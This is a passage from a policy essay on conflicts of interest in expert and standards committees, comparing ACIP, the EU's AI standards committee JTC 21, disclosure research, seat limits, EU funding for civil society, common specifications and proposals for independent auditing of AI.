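| Shares, royalties or ownership | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Kennedy's complaint had some historical basis, since 43% of members reported conflicts in 2000. He had also told senators that 97% of members had conflicts, but the report he cited was 25 years old and covered only one vaccine. Meetings in 2016–2024 averaged less than one member with a reported conflict, and these conflicts usually involved research funding, not personal income.

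The figures rely on what members reported, and many medical guideline authors have failed to report payments. But the USC Schaeffer Center, where Kanter works, pointed out that ACIP members may have listed ties that the government would not count as conflicts, such as company support for research on insurance coverage of vaccines. According to Think Global Health (2025), only one of the 17 people Kennedy removed had reported potential conflicts. She was a pediatrician who had run vaccine trials, and she had recused herself from discussions and decisions about vaccines related to her research.

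Kennedy then appointed eight new members, including known vaccine critics. By August 2025 the new committee had recommended flu vaccines without the preservative thimerosal and begun to review the national vaccination schedule, according to Particle News' *JAMA Study Finds Vaccine Panel Conflicts Minimal Before Kennedy's Overhaul*. Opponents had gone to court, and committees in both houses of Congress were asking questions. Democratic senators wrote to Kennedy that the new panel based its recommendations on "pseudoscience", Fierce Pharma's *Conflicts of interest at CDC's ACIP were at 'historic low'* reported. The senators were his political opponents, but they objected to the panel's use of evidence rather than to its members' financial interests.

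A strict ban on conflicts of interest would have removed one member. Kennedy removed 17 and chose their successors himself. He gained control of the committee by accusing it of bias as a whole, which he could not have done by judging each member separately. He may have believed the accusation. But his statement also complained that some members were "last-minute appointees of the Biden administration", which is a reason to want different people but not evidence of a financial tie. Elected governments may replace their advisers, but a government that wants different advice should give that as its reason, so that the public can judge it.

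A rule that excludes experts with industry ties could be misused against members of an AI committee. Many university researchers depend on AI companies for computing power, and many others used to work for one. If the rule disqualified experts for all such ties, nearly every expert would break it, and whoever enforced it could choose whom to remove. A government that disliked a strict standard could use the rule against the people who wrote that standard. A narrower rule with a published threshold that applied to both new and existing members would be much harder to misuse.

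### Would conflict rules empty JTC 21?

The European Commission's 2016 conflict-of-interest rules for its expert groups require independence from experts who join in a personal capacity. Companies and other organisations can also be members, and nobody expects their representatives to be neutral. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, set up under these rules, included people from Google and IBM. The Commission argued that such rules would shut AI providers out of JTC 21, but JTC 21 could also have two kinds of member and require a declaration of independence only from those who claim to be independent.

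Corporate Europe Observatory's specific demands, such as publishing experts' affiliations and making consultants name their clients, would not force any company's employee to leave. The Commission objected to publication, arguing that releasing working documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that someone would have to assess how naming the members would affect the two bodies' business model. Working documents might compete with the standards that CEN and CENELEC sell, but it is harder to see how a list of experts' employers would reduce those sales.

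The Commission has a stronger argument against a complete ban. Excluding everyone from companies and consultancies would still leave 65 of the 143 members whom Corporate Europe Observatory identified. But few of those 65 are likely to have seen how a commercial hiring system fails once thousands of employers are using it. Without that knowledge, they might write a test that no vendor could carry out or one that misses the most common faults.

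### Hearing companies without giving them a vote or the pen

A committee can hear from company experts without giving them a vote. The FDA has used "limited" waivers, which let an adviser with a conflict join the discussion but not vote. In March 2007 it proposed going further by barring anyone with more than $50,000 a year in industry ties from the committees and letting those with smaller ties speak but not vote, according to Quality Digest's *FDA Could Find Independent Experts* (2007).

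Barring experts with industry ties from voting may achieve less than it seems. The reviewer in Li's model has no vote, but the reviewer's bias still affects the decision because the committee acts on the reviewer's advice. JTC 21's experts already have no formal vote on the finished standards, so a useful rule would have to limit the part that those with industry ties play in writing the text.

Under such a rule, vendors' engineers might submit evidence and proposed wording for the hiring standard under their employer's name, and answer the editors' questions in a meeting with public minutes. The editors, who would have no financial ties, would then write the clause and publish their reasons for accepting or rejecting each proposal. If an engineer claimed that an outside test gave a different result on every run, the editors could ask for the data and have a laboratory repeat the test.

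The EU's code of practice came fairly close to this arrangement. Companies still won some of the changes they wanted, but the chairs kept outside testing in the text even though companies objected to it.

The editors would need to know enough to recognise a bad argument, and they would need to be paid, since standards take years to write. Twenty full-time editors, at an assumed €100,000 each per year, would cost €2 million a year. That is not a large sum for the Commission, which already gives about €4.2 million a year to the four organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment in all European standards work.

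Companies might respond by sending fewer or less experienced people, since they now volunteer their staff partly to influence the text. They would still have a reason to take part, because a standard written without their evidence could be expensive to follow. The greater danger, which ACIP illustrates, may be that whoever appoints the editors would gain much of the influence the companies lost. A Commission that wanted lighter regulation could choose editors who agreed with it, and none of them would have a financial tie to declare.

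## Which other safeguards work, and would they work for AI?

An AI committee that keeps its industry experts can make them disclose their ties, limit how many seats they hold or pay other people to attend. Governments can also check the committee's text, write the text themselves or get advice elsewhere. These safeguards preserve more expertise than exclusion does, but companies can get around most of them.

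### Disclosure

Disclosure takes little effort. Experts state who pays them, and listeners are supposed to allow for possible bias. In 2005 the researchers Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment testing whether listeners allow for it enough.

Some participants guessed the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. They earned more for accurate guesses. Other participants examined the jars up close and advised the guessers. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. The table gives rounded averages.

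| What the adviser earned more for | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16 | $14 |
| A high guess, and the guesser did not know | $20 | $17 |
| A high guess, and the guesser knew | $24 | $18 |

Guessers who knew about the adviser's incentive discounted the advice more than those who didn't. But their advisers had raised the advice by about $4, so these guessers still guessed about $1 higher. They also made larger errors and earned less.

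Lexchin describes two possible reasons. In *strategic exaggeration*, advisers expect listeners to discount what they say, so they inflate it. In *moral licensing*, people who have just done something honest feel entitled to behave worse.

The advisers in this experiment could not turn down the incentive, but real experts can often refuse a consulting job. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose a conflict tended to avoid having one, and so gave better advice. Sah later found that disclosure could also make advisers less biased if the setting reminded them of a professional duty to put clients first.

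However, experts do not always avoid conflicts of interest. The American Psychiatric Association had a new conflict-of-interest policy when it prepared the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, but the share of task force members with ties to drug companies still rose from 57% to nearly 70%, according to *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* (*PLoS Medicine* editors, 2012). Everyone responsible for the section on sleep disorders had such ties.

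Members of a standards committee are also better placed than the guessers, because they know the subject and can ask for data. Disclosure probably helps people outside the committee most. Pham-Kanter could compare drug advisers' votes only because the FDA had made their ties public. Disclosure also revealed that a third of the people linked to Qualcomm in the 802.20 group did not work for the company.

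Both benefits depend on honest declarations. Payment records showed that many medical guideline authors had left payments out of their declarations, but no comparable records cover what AI companies pay academics and consultants. JTC 21 does not even publish its experts' employers.

### Limits on seats

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards organisations in the United States, expects a balance of interests on the bodies that approve standards. Its usual test is that no single type of interest has more than a third of the members for a safety standard, or a majority for other standards. The basic types are producers, users and people with a general interest.

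The US Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government on health, instead proposed limiting the number of people with conflicts of interest, whatever type of organisation they came from. *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) recommended that a guideline panel have no such members if possible, and otherwise only a minority. The chair should have no conflict. Members should sell investments that the guideline could affect and give up marketing work and seats on companies' advisory boards. Pham-Kanter later found that, among drug advisers, those who sat on companies' advisory boards were the most inclined to favour the sponsor.

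Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 members of JTC 21, of whom 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies. Whether this group would meet the American limits depends largely on how one classifies the consultants.

| Rule | Most seats allowed out of 143 | If consultants are separate from industry (54 seats) | If consultants count as industry (78 seats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANSI, safety standards | 47 | Too many | Too many |
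| ANSI, other standards | 71 | Within the limit | Too many |
| Institute of Medicine | 71 | Within the limit | Too many |

The group exceeds ANSI's safety limit in both cases. JTC 21 could bring it within the limit by adding 19 people from outside industry in the first case and 91 in the second.

JTC 21 could not apply the Institute of Medicine's rule today because the rule requires information about each person, and consultants do not have to name their clients. If everyone from a corporation had a conflict, and 17 of the 24 consultants had AI companies as clients, people with conflicts would hold 71 of the 143 seats, just within the limit. One more such consultant, or one academic with a grant from an AI company, would put them in the majority.

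ANSI's rule needs less information but is easier to evade. Many companies both make and use AI, so they could choose whichever category had room. If seven of the 54 corporate members described themselves as users, producers would have 47 seats and meet the limit without any change in membership.

A limit on industry's seats also has to apply where the decision is made. For European standards, that is in the national mirror committees. Industry had 30 of the 52 seats on the Dutch committee, where ANSI's limit for safety standards would allow 17. Limiting seats on the expert panel would not have stopped the American steel makers, who filled the annual meeting with their supporters instead.

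The argument for such limits relies more on arithmetic than on evidence that they improve standards. Panels may also ignore them. Justin Kung and colleagues reported in 2012 that fewer than half of the medical guidelines they surveyed gave any information about conflicts of interest. Among those that did, more than two-thirds of the chairs had a conflict. Most of the guidelines surveyed predated the Institute's rules, so the figures show how much had to change but not whether the rules worked.

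The rule about chairs may be the most useful part for AI standards, because convenors have a lot of influence and a committee needs far fewer neutral convenors than neutral members.

### Paying other people to attend

Another way to balance a committee is to pay for people who could not otherwise afford to attend. The EU does this for four organisations. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission gave the average yearly grants and described what each does in JTC 21.

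| Organisation | Whom or what it represents | Average yearly grant | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Convenes the group that wrote EN 18286 |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

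The grants have to cover every subject on which Europe writes standards, from toys to batteries. If a full-time expert costs €100,000, the trade unions' grant would pay for fewer than four. The Commission has also funded some projects to help civil society and small firms take part in writing AI standards.

The largest grant goes to an organisation that represents small businesses. Small firms can be a useful check on large ones, especially when a clause would favour a big company's existing product. But a small vendor of hiring software may dislike outside testing even more than a large one, because it has fewer sales to spread the cost over. Only the other three organisations clearly represent people who do not sell AI.

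An evaluation the Commission published in 2025 found that EU money covers most of the four organisations' costs. The organisations still struggled with how long the process takes and how standards bodies are run, and they thought patchy participation at national level weakened their influence in Europe.

That last problem arises because consumer groups have a seat but no vote. If ANEC objects to a clause that lets vendors test their own hiring software, it can make its case in the working group, but the national standards bodies make the final decision. To change their votes, consumer groups would have to persuade mirror committees in up to 34 countries.

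The EU's advisory body for employers, unions and civil society reported on a hearing held in March 2026 (EESC, 2026). There, Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum said that the standards system put financial barriers in the way of civil society. He said that disabled people also faced accessibility barriers and unequal opportunities, particularly at national level. As well as more money, he wanted an accountable body to replace the present standards organisations in writing the standards that the Commission requests.

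Grants also create some dependence. An organisation that gets most of its money from the Commission may hesitate to criticise it, though ANEC and the others have less reason to avoid criticising companies.

### Minutes, review and common specifications

Publishing minutes and experts' affiliations would leave the drafting with JTC 21 but let outsiders see who asked for what. CEN and CENELEC say they have already done more than is customary to inform the public about AI standards, pointing to a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. But ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) itself warns that all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements, and refers readers who want details to their national standards body.

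The European Ombudsman has encouraged the Commission to press for more openness. Publishing full minutes might lead experts to say less in meetings and settle more in private. JTC 21 could avoid much of this by instead publishing its members' employers and clients and, like the chairs of the code of practice, the reasons for important changes to a draft.

The Commission, by contrast, reviews the finished text, whoever wrote it. That review was enough to rule out ISO/IEC 42001, but it cannot make a committee choose the stricter of two lawful drafts.

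The strongest form of public control is for the Commission to write the rules itself. Under Article 41 of the AI Act, it can adopt *common specifications* if, for example, the standards bodies deliver late or their standards do not adequately address fundamental rights. A company that follows a common specification gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. The Commission has said it would reconsider whether to use this power if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

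Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, are both involved in European AI standards and want common specifications to be normal for contested subjects. Under their proposal, reported in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, the standards bodies would continue to handle rules that mainly make products work together or set minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would preside over the drafting when providers' interests conflict with other people's, or when the need for protection is politically disputed.

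A standard file format for hiring software would go on the first track, and a limit on how much worse the software may treat women than men would go on the second. Many standards would involve both kinds of question. A rule on data quality, for instance, covers both technical matters, such as missing entries, and whether the data represent women fairly. Yeung and Shaw accept that someone still has to work out the criteria for choosing a track.

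The European consumer organisation BEUC recommended in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that standards should never define ethical values or fundamental rights. Lawmakers, rather than a committee, would then have to decide how much discrimination is too much. This is attractive in principle, but a law may be too slow and too general to set a separate limit for every kind of software.

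*Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Kommerskollegium, Sweden's trade agency, recommends reserving common specifications for well-defined exceptional cases and adding clearer safeguards to make the drafting transparent and inclusive. The worry about drafting is fair, because the Commission ran the process for the code of practice and providers still got workshops of their own. Having the Commission write the specifications would protect the public only if it also kept better records and gave other groups equal access.

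### The October 2026 proposal

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a law to replace the European Union's *Regulation on European standardisation* (2012), mainly to speed up the development of standards. The Commission expects the average time to develop a standard to fall from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Bonini (2026), in *Norme tecniche per le imprese, la proposta di regolamento*, puts the expected savings at €300 million a year.

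The proposal sets clearer deadlines and treats common specifications as a "targeted fallback measure", a much narrower role than the regular second track that Yeung and Shaw want. The Commission could also make more use of technical specifications written elsewhere, let interim documents support claims of conformity, and bring in other standards organisations for urgent or specialised work.

Other parts would help the public. European and national standards bodies would have stronger duties to secure effective participation by small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, and would face new transparency and accountability requirements. Anyone could read standards developed under EU law free of charge, which would put the Court's 2024 ruling into legislation.

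Companies that want legal certainty quickly would gain the most, because they could rely on an interim document while a committee finished the full standard. But CEN can currently publish a technical specification without the public enquiry that a full standard requires. If companies could use such documents to show conformity, vendors of hiring software could get legal protection from a text that job applicants' representatives had never had a chance to comment on. The final law could prevent this by requiring an enquiry for any document with legal effect.

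Organisations outside the official system would gain too. Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, expects open-source groups to benefit significantly. Whether the public also benefits depends on how the newly admitted organisations make decisions. Companies could regain some of the influence they lost at ETSI in the 2022 reform if they vote directly in these organisations.

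Industry groups disagree on this. Orgalim, which represents technology manufacturers, had argued for keeping the number of European standards organisations unchanged. DIGITALEUROPE's *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (2025) blamed the system's problems mainly on how officials had applied the old law rather than on the law itself. Established companies have learned to work through the existing committees, so they may have more to lose from a new route than newcomers.

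Small firms are divided about the proposal for a different reason. In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), SBS and two other business groups welcomed quicker legal certainty, but feared that the proposal would confine their role to standards requested by the Commission and that the cost of free access would leave less money for their experts. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, repeats the groups' call for stronger representation.

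Their point about money also applies to consumer groups and unions, which gain little from a stronger right to participate if they can no longer pay anyone to attend. JTC 21 may well finish its first AI standards before the European Parliament and the member states agree on the law.

### Scientific panels

A government with its own experts can check what companies tell it. The AI Act creates a scientific panel to help the AI Office supervise general-purpose models. Members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or models, may not take instructions from anyone, and must declare their interests publicly. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" that a model may pose a systemic risk.

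These rules are stricter than any that apply to JTC 21, and they weaken the argument that the EU cannot regulate AI without experts from AI companies. But the panel advises on enforcement and does not write standards. Its members may also know less about a company's newest model than the company's staff do. Independence from providers can also be hard to define, since a university laboratory may employ nobody from industry but depend on a company's free computing power.

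The United Nations has a looser rule for its scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. This cap stops one company from filling the panel, but ten companies with two people each could hold half the seats. The UN panel summarises research and has no power over companies, so a looser rule does less harm there than it would on a body that wrote binding tests.

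### Taking the choice of auditor away from the company

A panel of part-time scientists cannot test every model. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a market of private auditors under government oversight. A federal clearinghouse would accredit the auditors, collect fees from AI companies that opted in, and choose which auditor examined which company.

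The last step matters most because an auditor that a company has hired, and could replace, has a reason to be lenient. Under the proposal, an auditor would not lose its next job for writing a harsh report, because the company would not decide who gets that job.

Pollution audits in Gujarat, India, provide good evidence for this idea. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories chose and paid their auditors as usual. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much assignment alone would achieve.

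Checking an AI model is also harder than measuring smoke. Inspectors can recheck a chimney with the same instrument, but experts disagree about which tests would reveal a dangerous model. The clearinghouse would need minimum standards for auditors, and companies could try to influence those standards too.

Garcia and Siegel Singh overstate the problem slightly when they write that safety claims rely "entirely" on companies' own tests or on vendors that companies select, since the American and British institutes have tested models too. Their concern about political interference is better founded. They argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so private auditors should do the technical work. But a federal clearinghouse would still decide which auditors were accredited and which got each job, and a White House that wanted gentler reports could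 pressure it.

Another weakness is that companies choose whether to opt in, so those with the most to hide could stay out. The government could discourage this, for instance by buying AI only from companies that take part.

### What outsiders contribute when anyone can comment

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before making the rule final. Critics fear that companies can overwhelm this process with technical material that nobody else has the staff to answer. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this claim in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI.

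Businesses cited fewer sources than any other type of organisation. A business comment of typical length cited about four, while one from a university or a civil society group cited nine or ten. University comments cited research articles about eight times as often as business comments of the same length. Trade associations cited more law and government material than their members did, so a company can submit a lightly sourced comment and leave the legal argument to its association.

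This is encouraging evidence that enough expertise exists outside industry, but a citation count does not measure how useful a comment is. A regulator could learn more from one company's unpublished test results than from ten articles. Tran and colleagues also did not examine whether the comments changed any rules. They cite Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

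Companies also need public comments less than other groups do. A university researcher may have no other way to reach officials, but a company can meet them, testify to Congress and hire lobbyists, and may save its best evidence for those channels.

Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between how often businesses and other organisations cited their own work, though they had expected businesses to do so more. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 organisations of various types. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38% for universities. The business figure comes from only 117 citations, and peer review is slow for such a fast-moving field.

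Europe's AI bodies accept comments from outsiders too, but JTC 21 invites them only once it has a complete draft. By then, experts have chosen the definitions and may have spent years negotiating the text. If JTC 21 asked for evidence before anyone started writing, a university's research on biased hiring software could arrive at the same time as a vendor's internal policy.
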